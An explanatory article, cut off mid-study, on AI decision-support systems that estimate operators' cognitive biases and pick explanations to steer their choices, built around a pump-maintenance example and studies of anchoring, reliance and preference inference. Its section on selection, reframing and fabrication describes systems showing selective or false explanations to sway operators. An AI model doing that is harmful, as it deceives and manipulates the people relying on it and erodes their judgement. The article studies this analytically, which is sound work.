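# How AI systems model the cognitive biases of the people they advise and choose explanations to steer them

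## The operator, the recommendation and the explanation

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning system proposes an answer or action and a person decides whether to accept it. Doctors, judges, bankers and maintenance technicians already work this way. The operator is the worker who uses the advice and makes the decision, not the company that installs the system. The recommendation is the proposed answer or action, and the explanation is whatever appears on the screen to support it or to inform the decision.

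Most systems can produce several explanations for one recommendation. If a system also records how each operator responds, its developers can add a response model, which predicts an operator's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation shown. The system can then show the explanation that is predicted to do best on some objective, such as agreement with the system or the share of correct decisions. Steering means choosing what a person sees because of its predicted effect on their decision. The term is neutral and also applies to a teacher who picks an example that a pupil will grasp.

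The idea draws on three fields. The first is decision support, in which a system makes recommendations to a human operator. According to *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), the most common way to help people use a model's recommendations is to add explanations of how the model works. Those explanations come from the second field, explainable AI (XAI), a set of methods for making the outputs of complex models understandable. The third is behavioural economics, which builds on psychology. It contributed the finding that people's judgement errs in predictable directions, and also the nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any option or changing incentives much.

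Research that combines the operator, the recommendation and the explanation is fairly recent. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues asked in *BIASeD* (2022) whether AI systems could learn to frame explanations so that people find them more trustworthy. In a systematic review, Astrid Bertrand and colleagues found 53 cognitive biases across 37 papers and concluded that explanations can worsen biases as well as reduce them. Brand (2023) summarises the review in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*. There is less evidence on any single named bias, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the empirical research as sparse.

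### The pump

Suppose a maintenance engineer at a chemical plant looks after a few dozen pumps. The monitoring system estimates a 62 percent chance that one of them, a cooling-water pump, will fail within the week, and recommends stopping it for a bearing inspection. The inspection would halt production for four hours, compared with about two days if the pump seized. Several true statements could support the recommendation: vibration has risen for nine days, the bearing is running 14 degrees hotter than usual, it is past its service interval, and two pumps of the same type showed the same pattern before they failed. But the engineer knows that a colleague fitted a new coupling last week, which can change the vibration readings even if the bearing has no fault.

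Each cycle starts with a case, which consists of the readings, alarms and work orders for one pump at one moment. The system uses these to compute a recommendation, which it displays with an explanation. The engineer then stops the pump or lets it run. The software logs her decision and, later, the outcome, and updates its model of her before the next prediction of how she will respond to a vibration trend. The outcome entry is often incomplete, because if she stops the pump and replaces the bearing, nobody finds out whether the old one would have lasted the week. The log also omits her reasons, so what looks like a bias may be a preference or a cost that nobody recorded.

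Much of this loop already exists in trucking. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) studied several hundred technicians at a large private fleet that bought a breakdown-prediction tool in March 2020. An alert from the tool raised the probability of an engine repair in the same week by 18 percentage points, compared with an ordinary weekly rate of 10.5 percent. They also inferred the technicians' beliefs about breakdown risk from logged repairs and sensor data. Those beliefs predicted breakdowns better with the tool than without it, scoring 0.704 against 0.598 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The alerts depended only on sensor readings and fault codes, so two technicians looking at the same truck would have received the same alert, whereas a system that steers people would also vary the display by person.

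### Five biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning, usually Bayes' rule for beliefs and expected utility for choices.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 in groups that saw it stop at 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchored engineer who reads "62 percent" before looking through the readings settles at 55, though she would have said 30 unaided.

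An engineer with automation bias hardly looks at the readings, which distinguishes this bias from anchoring, though the two are easy to confuse. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes people using automated cues in place of vigilant searching. The engineer then makes omission errors, such as missing a leaking seal because no alarm went off, or commission errors, such as stopping a healthy pump because of an instruction on the screen.

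Confirmation bias favours what a person already thinks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who give too much weight to evidence for their presumed diagnosis and ignore evidence against it. Our engineer, convinced that the new coupling explains the vibration, takes every quiet hour as proof and dismisses the temperature.

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead people to make different choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was worded as "200 people will be saved" and by 22 percent when it was worded as "400 people will die". For the engineer, "a 38 percent chance of running through the week" and "a 62 percent chance of failing"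 describe the same risk.

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The engineer will give up more to avoid losing two days of output than to gain two extra days. The effect of describing an option as a loss is not always obvious, since Tversky and Kahneman also found that people facing losses often prefer a gamble to a certain loss. A screen that describes the stop as four hours of lost production might therefore make her more willing to risk letting the pump run.

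Some of these tendencies fit in one formula. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, start from a Bayesian decision maker and put an exponent on each ingredient of the judgement. For the pump it reads:

odds of a fault = (evidence in the readings)^α × (evidence in the system's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

"Evidence" here is the ratio of how probable the readings, or the system's output including its explanation, would be with a failing bearing to how probable they would be with a sound one. A Bayesian has all three exponents at 1 and acts on the fault when the odds exceed 1. Anchoring means that β is above 1, and confirmation bias means that γ is above 1. Suppose the engineer's prior odds are 1 to 4, and the ratio is 2 for the readings and 3 for the output. With all exponents at 1, the odds are 0.25 × 2 × 3 = 1.5, and she stops the pump. With γ at 2, they fall to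 0.25² × 2 × 3 = 0.375, and she lets it run. If the readings are neutral, their ratio is 1. A Bayesian then gets 0.25 × 1 × 3 = 0.75 and lets the pump run, while an engineer with β at 2 gets 0.25 × 1 × 3² = 2.25 and stops it. The cut-off at 1 treats a missed fault and an unnecessary stop as equally bad, which is wrong for this pump. A missed fault risks losing two days and an unnecessary stop four hours, so stopping makes sense at much lower odds.

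### What an explanation contains and what it omits

A feature attribution scores how much each of the model's inputs contributed to a particular output. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both are additive, meaning that a base value plus the scores equals the output in SHAP and approximates it in LIME. The pump's 62 percent might break down into a base of 5 for an average pump, plus 30 for vibration, 18 for bearing temperature and 12 for the overdue service, minus 3 for a normal discharge pressure.

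The methods calculate their scores differently. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) explains that LIME fits a linear regression that imitates the model near the case being explained, while SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. The Shapley value for vibration is the average change in the output when vibration is revealed to the model, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats the explanation as a model in its own right and shows that only one way of assigning scores meets three requirements. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes in a way that never shrinks that input's contribution.

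That uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen the value function, the rule for what the model's output would be if only some inputs were known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't settle this choice, which matters. An analyst could fill in an unknown bearing temperature with the plant average, or with the typical temperature of pumps that vibrate this much. Because heat and vibration tend to rise together, the two rules divide the credit differently, though both sets of scores still add up to 62.

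SHAP was by far the most used method in the studies that *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) surveyed. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X in Heavy-Duty Scania Trucks*, Dimidov and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain individual predictions, arguing that engineers and fleet managers need the reasoning behind each suggestion.

Free-text explanations are newer. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which a language model writes a summary and advice for maintenance staff. Conventional code first assembles the evidence from work orders, meter histories and known failure modes, and fixed rules check the overall verdict. The system was tried on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites. A second language model checked the statements against the evidence and rated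 fewer than 1 percent as unsupported.

A faithful explanation correctly reports what drove the system's output. A supported explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, "The bearing is past its service interval" may be true according to the maintenance log, but it is unfaithful if the service interval did not affect the calculation.

Showing technicians all the data would give them too much to read. Harris and Yellen report that a heavy truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day, and that a typical technician is responsible for 30 to 60 trucks, which makes at least 120,000 measurements a day for one person. The alerts contained only information already in the data available to the technicians, but in a form that someone could use. Even a full list of scores may be too much. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) explains one air-leak alarm in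 two ways, with a Shapley diagram of many features and with a one-line rule that names a reading at a single compressor valve. The rule is easier to act on but leaves out everything except that reading.

Every explanation leaves something out, and someone decides what to omit. Explanations of automated decisions such as credit refusals highlight some features and withhold others. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this gives unchecked power to whoever makes the decision and issues the explanation.

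### Selection, reframing and fabrication

Steering has three levels. The first is selection, which means choosing among true explanations. If the engineer seems, from the log, to distrust vibration data but act on temperature, the screen shows the 14-degree temperature figure first. Each statement is accurate, but together they may give an inaccurate picture, for instance if the screen lists three reasons to stop and omits the normal pressure, which counted against stopping.

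Reframing changes the wording or emphasis of a message but keeps its content, as when "38 percent chance of running through the week" becomes "62 percent chance of failing". *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied how presentation can mislead people even when the content is accurate. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered licensing-exam questions, first alone and then after reading a language model's analysis. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but in 2.81 percent of cases, averaged across models, a participant abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. How much of that harm came from wording is unclear, because the analyses also differed in content and some were mistaken. The researchers isolated wording only in a separate test that used language models as the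 decision makers.

Fabrication means showing an explanation that is not true of the system. Suppose that, according to the log, this engineer nearly always acts on pressure problems, and the screen shows discharge pressure as the main reason for stopping. Pressure actually lowered the estimate by 3 points. The advice to stop could still be right.

### Counting reliance

Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The overreliance rate is a share of the wrong recommendations, and the underreliance rate is a share of the right ones. Suppose the engineer receives 200 recommendations in a year, 160 right and 40 wrong. If she follows 24 of the wrong ones, her overreliance is 60 percent, and if she rejects 16 of the right ones, her underreliance is 10 percent. She decides correctly 160 times, as often as if she had followed every recommendation.

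Overreliance can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions were simulated and the researchers planted 12 errors in the last 40 cases, so these figures do not apply directly to clinics.

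Such rates can mislead, because an engineer who stops the pump may have intended to stop it anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes access to the prediction the person made before seeing the recommendation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) likewise treats reliance as the difference, case by case, between decisions with and without AI support. It found that explanations containing examples went with more reliance on incorrect recommendations, although they seemed to make the model easier to interpret.

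Cheng and colleagues also collected first answers, and found both overreliance and underreliance. Participants who began with the right answer and then read an incorrect analysis switched to a wrong answer 10.3 percent of the time. Those who began with a wrong answer and then read a correct analysis switched to the right answer only 36.4 percent of the time, so underreliance was more common among these participants. The pump log records only the engineer's final decision, so nobody can tell from it whether the screen changed her mind on a given day or she would have stopped the pump anyway.

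## Estimating a person's biases from past decisions

To estimate the engineer's bias, an analyst needs to know what judgement she would have made without the screen, which the pump log doesn't record. The most direct way to find out is to ask her before the recommendation appears and again afterwards. Software can also record each time she overrides a recommendation and how many seconds she takes to answer.

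Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed the decisions of 26 players in a naval strategy game. Players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with advice from two AI agents. The log recorded each agent's suggestion, the player's action, the decision time and the final score. Players saw the suggestions before they entered a decision, so the log contained no judgement made before the advice to compare with their action.

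Overrides and response times are ambiguous without that comparison. An engineer who accepts a recommendation in two seconds may have skipped the readings or seen at once that the case was easy. If she rejects one, she may distrust the system or know about the new coupling.

### The weight on the system's figure

Suppose the engineer first puts the risk of failure at 20 percent. The system then shows 60 percent, and her final estimate is 50. She has moved 30 of the 40 points that separated her from the system:

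weight on the system = (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75

Psychologists call this fraction the weight of advice. It is 0 if she ignores the system and 1 if she adopts its figure.

A weight of 0.75 shows a bias only if it differs from the weight that was justified. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the number on the wheel carried no information, so the justified weight was zero and any shift towards the number counted as anchoring. The system's 60 percent does carry information, so it should move her estimate, by an amount that depends on how accurate she and the system have been in the past. If their errors have been unrelated and typically the same size, the most accurate average gives each estimate a weight of 0.5. She should then have finished at 40 percent, and her excess weight is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the errors are unrelated but her average squared error has been three times the system's,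 0.75 is the justified weight.

She may also have had reasons that aren't in the log. For example, if she watched a technician recalibrate the temperature sensor that morning, she had good grounds to trust the system more than usual on this pump. The log would contain the same three numbers even though she wasn't biased. The excess of 0.25 therefore measures bias only if the analyst knows everything relevant that she knew.

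The same answers give β, the exponent on the system's output in the formula for biased judgement. Going from 20 to 50 percent multiplies her odds of a fault by 4, while going from 20 to 40 percent would have multiplied them by about 2.67. Since 2.67 to the power 1.4 is roughly 4, her β in this case is about 1.4.

One case is weak evidence, especially when the person's first estimate is close to the system's. If her first estimate is 58 percent, the system's is 60, and her final estimate is 61, her weight on the system's estimate is 1.5, although she moved by only 3 percentage points. An analyst needs many cases and has to exclude those where the first estimate nearly matched the system's.

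### From choices to a probability of bias

Most logs contain choices rather than percentages, so the analyst needs a model of how a person chooses. In its general form, the model gives the probability of a choice for any combination of preferences, beliefs and bias. A common version is

P(choice | preferences, beliefs, bias) ∝ e^(c × value of the choice)

where the value is the one that the person expects, given what she wants, what she believes and how her bias distorts either. The number c measures consistency. At c = 0 she chooses at random, and as c grows she picks the option with the highest expected value more and more reliably. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

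P(preferences, beliefs, bias | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, beliefs, bias) × P(preferences, beliefs, bias)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the analyst found each combination before looking at the log.

In the earlier pump case with neutral readings, the odds of a fault were 0.75 without anchoring (β = 1) and 2.25 with it (β = 2). If the advantage of stopping is the logarithm of those odds and c is 1, she stops the pump with probability odds / (1 + odds), which is 43 percent without anchoring and 69 percent with it. If she stops the pump in eight of ten such cases, that record is about 13 times as probable under anchoring. An analyst who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put 93 percent on anchoring.

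This conclusion depends on having only two hypotheses. An engineer with no anchoring might count a missed fault as three times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which is a mild view given how much longer a seized pump halts production. Her weighted odds would be 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so she would also stop the pump 69 percent of the time. No number of cases of this kind can distinguish her from the anchored engineer.

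Cases where the system's output points away from a fault can distinguish the anchored engineer from the cautious one. When the ratio is one third instead of 3, the anchored engineer stops the pump 3 percent of the time and the cautious one 20 percent. Varying the cases works here because the analyst has allowed only a few explanations for the engineer's decisions.

### Anchoring and time

β comes from a formula by Rastogi and colleagues, who measured anchoring by how often people agree with the system. In their model, a higher β makes agreement more likely, and in the limit the person always agrees. The measure only works on tasks where the person has some reason to disagree, so the researchers deliberately included such cases.

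In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, each worker judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction, with a limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight of the 36, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per extra second (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). On the remaining cases, disagreement stayed near 10 percent at every time limit. The researchers' explanation is that moving away from an anchor, here the AI's prediction, takes effort, and people stop once they reach a plausible answer.

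It is less clear how much of the agreement was bias. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure, but only 58.3 percent of the predictions in the test were right. Someone who believes the 85 percent figure has good reason to defer. Extra time may also have let people read the ten facts properly, which would raise the exponent on the readings, α, without changing β. We can't determine from an agreement rate alone whether α or β changed.

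Because time is scarce at work, Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time on cases where the AI has low confidence in its prediction. They proved that this is the best allocation if extra time makes people more accurate on low-confidence cases and less accurate on high-confidence ones. Their second experiment tested the proposal with 479 people, who each worked through 40 cases. Participants saw three useful facts that the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI. Among the groups that saw its predictions, one had about 18 seconds for every case, and another had either 10 or 25 seconds at random. Two more groups had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for high-confidence ones, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence labeled as low or high.

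Overall accuracy was between 61.0 and 61.9 percent in every group, including the one without the AI. The label and the extra time together helped only when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In those cases, the group with the label was right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 to 37.5 percent in the other groups that saw the predictions. People working without the AI got 61.8 percent of these cases right, so the label and extra time recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the wrong predictions. Extra time without the label had almost no effect. No group saw the label under equal time limits, so the label alone might have produced the improvement.

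How often a person agrees with the AI must also be compared with how often they would give the same answer without seeing its predictions. The group without the AI matched the predictions it wasn't shown in 62.3 percent of cases, but a baseline for one engineer would have to come from her own unaided answers.

### Preferences, beliefs and biases together

The cautious engineer and the anchored engineer show why an analyst cannot estimate a bias first and preferences afterwards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, estimate biases, preferences and beliefs together. Their example of a bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110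 after 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind when day 30 comes.

The researchers simulated people walking through a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A "naive" walker sets out for the cafe without foreseeing that the donuts will tempt them, passes a donut store and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker expects the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store. The software calculates how probable the observed route would be under different combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and consistency. If the walker is naive, a route that heads for the cafe but ends at the donut store implies that they value the cafe more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but that the difference is small enough for temptation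 to win.

In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The software estimated a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the cafe. A model without discounting infers a preference for donuts from the same visits and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed the routes to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, that result is indistinguishable from an even split. Agreement with human judges is also a weak test because the judges may make the same mistakes as the model, and the researchers call for other standards.

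Mistaken beliefs can also explain such choices. A walker who takes the long way to the cafe when the noodle shop is closed may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. People who were not assured that the walker knew the town attributed the routes to preferences or mistaken beliefs more often than to temptation. The engineer's record is ambiguous in the same way. If she leaves a pump running past its service date, she may be discounting a future breakdown, or she may not know that the service is overdue.

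A bias can make a person's choices more informative to an analyst who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person chooses a path near a hole, with two rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the choice reveals which one that is. But an analyst who mistook the optimist for a rational person would misjudge how much the optimist valued the reward.

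### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person if they already knew what that person would do in every possible situation. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner is the procedure, including any biases, that turns those wants into behaviour.

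Even this does not determine what the engineer wants. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can output that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The engineer might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, want exactly what she does and carry it out perfectly, or want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the action that serves her wants least. All three accounts fit her log, as does the ordinary one in which she wants to avoid breakdowns and relies a little too much on the screen.

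When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of wants and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In any reasonable programming language, the three strange accounts are about as short as possible, because a brief instruction builds each of them from the behaviour. Every sensible account also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. Simplicity alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the engineer wants the pump to run or to fail.

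Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the strange ones. They argue that it has to include a great deal of detail about a person's biases. For anchoring, it would have to specify how far a given number sways a given person and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also ask whether anyone can measure anchoring in one individual rather than across a sample, as a system that adapts to each operator has to do.

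The engineer's colleagues would reject the strange accounts immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people can do this because they share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, and people do not fully agree on them. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may also be too weak to decide between plausible accounts, since most engineers would find both the cautious colleague and the anchored one believable.

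Accurate predictions do not confirm an estimate of a person's biases, because the rival accounts of her decisions all predict the same behaviour. This matters little if the system aims only to get her agreement, since it then only needs to predict what she will do after each explanation. If it aims to help her decide well by her own standards, a mistaken account could lead it to steer her away from caution that she would defend on reflection.

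### Assumptions that help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner and then searched for the preferences that would make this planner produce the observed behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this can't distinguish someone who chooses the best actions for their preferences from someone with the opposite preferences who always chooses the worst. To tell them apart, one version of the method used knowledge of what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and the other assumed that the person was close to optimal.

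All the people in the experiment were simulated. The twelve kinds, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewards or penalties. The researchers scored each method by acting on the preferences it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum reward this earned.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
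| Assume that the person is rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, knowing the goals in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal behaviour | about 85% |
| Learn the planner without either assumption | about 0% |

The last row shows that the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe occurs in practice. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the two learned planners earned 86.9 and 86.2 percent of the maximum, while an exact planner earned 98.1 percent, because the neural network only approximates planning. The exact planner also earned at least 96 percent for most simulated people who were biased but consistent, but only 8.7 percent for two of the kinds that acted with random noise. In these grids, unmodelled inconsistency reduced earnings more than bias did. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems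 will need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

A training simulator could give the engineer tasks in which her goals are known. If her only instruction there is to minimise lost hours, an analyst can attribute her errors to her reasoning. The estimate applies to the plant only if she reasons the same way in both places. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, since people may have different habits for different tasks.

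Planted errors, such as the reversed recommendations used by Rastogi and colleagues, would also help show whether she follows the system against clear readings. On a live pump, though, a single planted error could lose two days of output. It is safer to plant errors in the simulator, or to record her first judgement before she sees any advice. Even a first judgement does not show whether the screen's effect on her decision was justified.

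An analyst can also look at how the engineer reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house against a confident opponent, Bob, and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his manner that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour helps distinguish the two motives. A record of which readings the engineer opened before deciding would be similar evidence, if her employer may lawfully collect it.

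### Which biases to look for

Estimating a person's biases starts with a list of candidates. Psychologists have described roughly 200 biases, and Gulati and colleagues chose 20 that have good evidence and seem relevant to AI. They sorted them by the stage of a decision they affect, because there is no accepted theory of what causes them. The examples on the right apply one bias from each stage to the pump.

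| Stage | Biases | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Decoy effect, framing, anchoring, pseudocertainty | The engineer stops the pump at "62 percent chance of failing" but not at "38 percent chance of running" |
| Interpretation | Conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect, gambler's fallacy, hyperbolic discounting | She ignores how rarely this type of pump fails |
| Value attribution | Halo effect, IKEA effect, risk aversion, social desirability | She trusts the system on pumps because it did well on compressors |
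| Recall | False memory, self-reference, serial position, peak-end rule | She remembers the first and last alarms of a shift and forgets the rest |
| Decision | Status quo bias, shared information bias, naive allocation, take-the-best | She leaves the pump running because it is running now |

Gulati and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people dealt with other people, animals or objects. They consider it unclear whether the same biases appear when people deal with AI systems, or how strongly. An analyst who bases a prior on those experiments may therefore expect too much bias.

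Order effects, for example, occur when the sequence of information changes a judgement, such as when early impressions count for too much. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI system succeed first came to rely on it too much, while people who saw it fail first underestimated it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues looked for the effect in two larger experiments with 713 people in total (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, 2025).

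Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no classifier, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, of which 60 percent had a correct box. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third group saw them spread evenly.

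The order of the errors made little difference. Its clearest effect was on difficult images with a wrong box. Agreement on these images, measured as the overlap between the participant's final box and the model's, averaged 0.19 for people who had met most of the errors early and 0.24 in each of the other groups. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness ranged from 3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between groups. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions with a pretended update in between. The number of errors in the first session had no significant effect on agreement in the second, which averaged 0.61 to 0.63 in all groups.

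A system built to counteract order effects would have had almost nothing to correct in this task. The result may not apply to pumps, since finding a face takes no expertise and participants could correct the model's errors themselves. Opposite reactions could also have canceled out in the group averages. Each participant saw only one order, so the experiments cannot show how any one person would have responded to a different order.

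An accurate estimate may become outdated. In the naval game, Parakh and Feigh found that players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones. They often misjudged which decisions had caused a failure and tended to blame one of the two AI agents, so their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. If the engineer reacts the same way, she may give the system much less weight than usual in the week after a false alarm.

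## Predicting how an explanation will change a decision

A response model only has to predict how likely each decision is after a given explanation, so it doesn't have to identify a bias. For example, an anchored engineer and a cautious one can both stop the pump 69 percent of the time for different reasons, and a model that predicts 69 percent is accurate for both.

The simplest response model is a table of frequencies. Suppose the system recommended stopping the pump in 80 similar cases. The screen showed vibration first in 40 of them, and the engineer stopped the pump in 18. It showed temperature first in the other 40, and she stopped the pump in 28. From these counts, the system predicts a 45 percent chance that she will stop the pump if vibration comes first and a 70 percent chance if temperature does. The table doesn't explain why she reacts differently.

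The prediction holds only if the pumps described on the two screens were alike. If the software put temperature first whenever the bearing was very hot, she may have responded to the heat itself rather than to the order of the statements. An analyst can rule this out by randomizing which statement comes first.

A table will also have no data for most combinations of case and screen, because four statements can appear in 24 different orders and readings vary from pump to pump. The analyst therefore needs a model that can generalize from old cases to new ones.

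A black-box predictor, such as a neural network, picks up any pattern that links the inputs to the decisions. A psychological model starts with an account of how people decide and leaves only a few numbers to estimate for each person, so it can work with less data if the account is roughly right. A reviewer can also ask what those numbers mean. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues for psychological models that assume people use their limited time and attention sensibly, because this assumption could improve predictions and help them generalise.

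### A model of shifting weights

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, built a psychological model and compared it with general-purpose predictors. They treat AI assistance as a nudge that changes how much weight a person gives to each piece of information. Their starting point is the person's judgement without any AI:

probability of "yes" = logistic(w · x)

Here x lists the features of the case, each scaled from 0 to 1, and w lists the person's weight on each feature. The score w · x is the weighted sum of the features, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability. The model predicts "yes" if the probability is above 0.5.

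People weigh features differently, so Li and colleagues estimate a bell-shaped distribution of feature weights from decisions people made without AI. To predict a new person's decision, they average its probability over that distribution.

Suppose we know that the engineer's weights are 1.5 for vibration, 1 for bearing temperature and −2.5 for how normal the discharge pressure is. Today's readings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, so her score is 1.2 + 0.6 − 2.25 = −0.45. That gives a 39 percent probability that she will stop the pump, so the model predicts that she will let it run.

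With immediate assistance, she sees the recommendation and the AI's confidence straight away:

new weights = w + d × c × δ

The direction d is +1 if the AI recommends "yes" and −1 if it recommends "no", and c is its confidence, from 0.5 to 1. The list δ contains the person's shift on each feature. Positive values mean she moves towards the recommendation, and negative values mean she distrusts the AI and moves away. Suppose δ is 0.5 on every reading and the AI recommends stopping with confidence 0.62. Each weight rises by 0.31, her score rises to 0.26, and the probability of stopping becomes 57 percent, so the model now predicts a stop.

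In this formula, the shift multiplies the readings, so a recommendation barely affects a case in which every reading is close to 0, however confident the AI is. Real people probably don't behave that way.

With a delayed recommendation, the person answers first. The model discards any weights that are inconsistent with that answer and then applies one of two shifts:

new weights = w + d × δ_agree, if the AI agrees with the first answer

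new weights = w + d × δ_disagree, if it does not

With explanation only, the person sees which features mattered most to the AI but not what it recommends:

probability of "yes" = δ × logistic(score of highlighted features) + (1 − δ) × logistic(score of the rest)

In this formula, δ is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that goes to the highlighted features. Suppose it is 0.7 for the engineer. If the screen highlights vibration and temperature, those two readings imply an 86 percent probability of stopping and the pressure implies 10 percent, so the weighted average is 63 percent. If the screen highlights temperature and pressure instead, the average is 34 percent. Changing only the highlights changes the model's prediction from stopping to not stopping, and steering depends on predictions of this kind.

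This formula cannot describe a person who ignores the highlights, whatever the value of δ. Such a person would judge all the readings together, but the formula always averages two separate judgements.

### The diabetes experiment

Li and colleagues tested the framework on online workers in the United States, who judged whether patients had diabetes. Each patient's profile listed gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, current blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The AI was right 87 percent of the time. Each worker judged 30 cases after five practice cases with feedback.

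The researchers assigned workers at random to one of four groups and kept the 202 who passed an attention check. Of these, 53 worked without AI, 50 had immediate assistance, 53 had a delayed recommendation and 46 saw explanations only. The explanations highlighted the two features that most influenced the AI's output according to SHAP.

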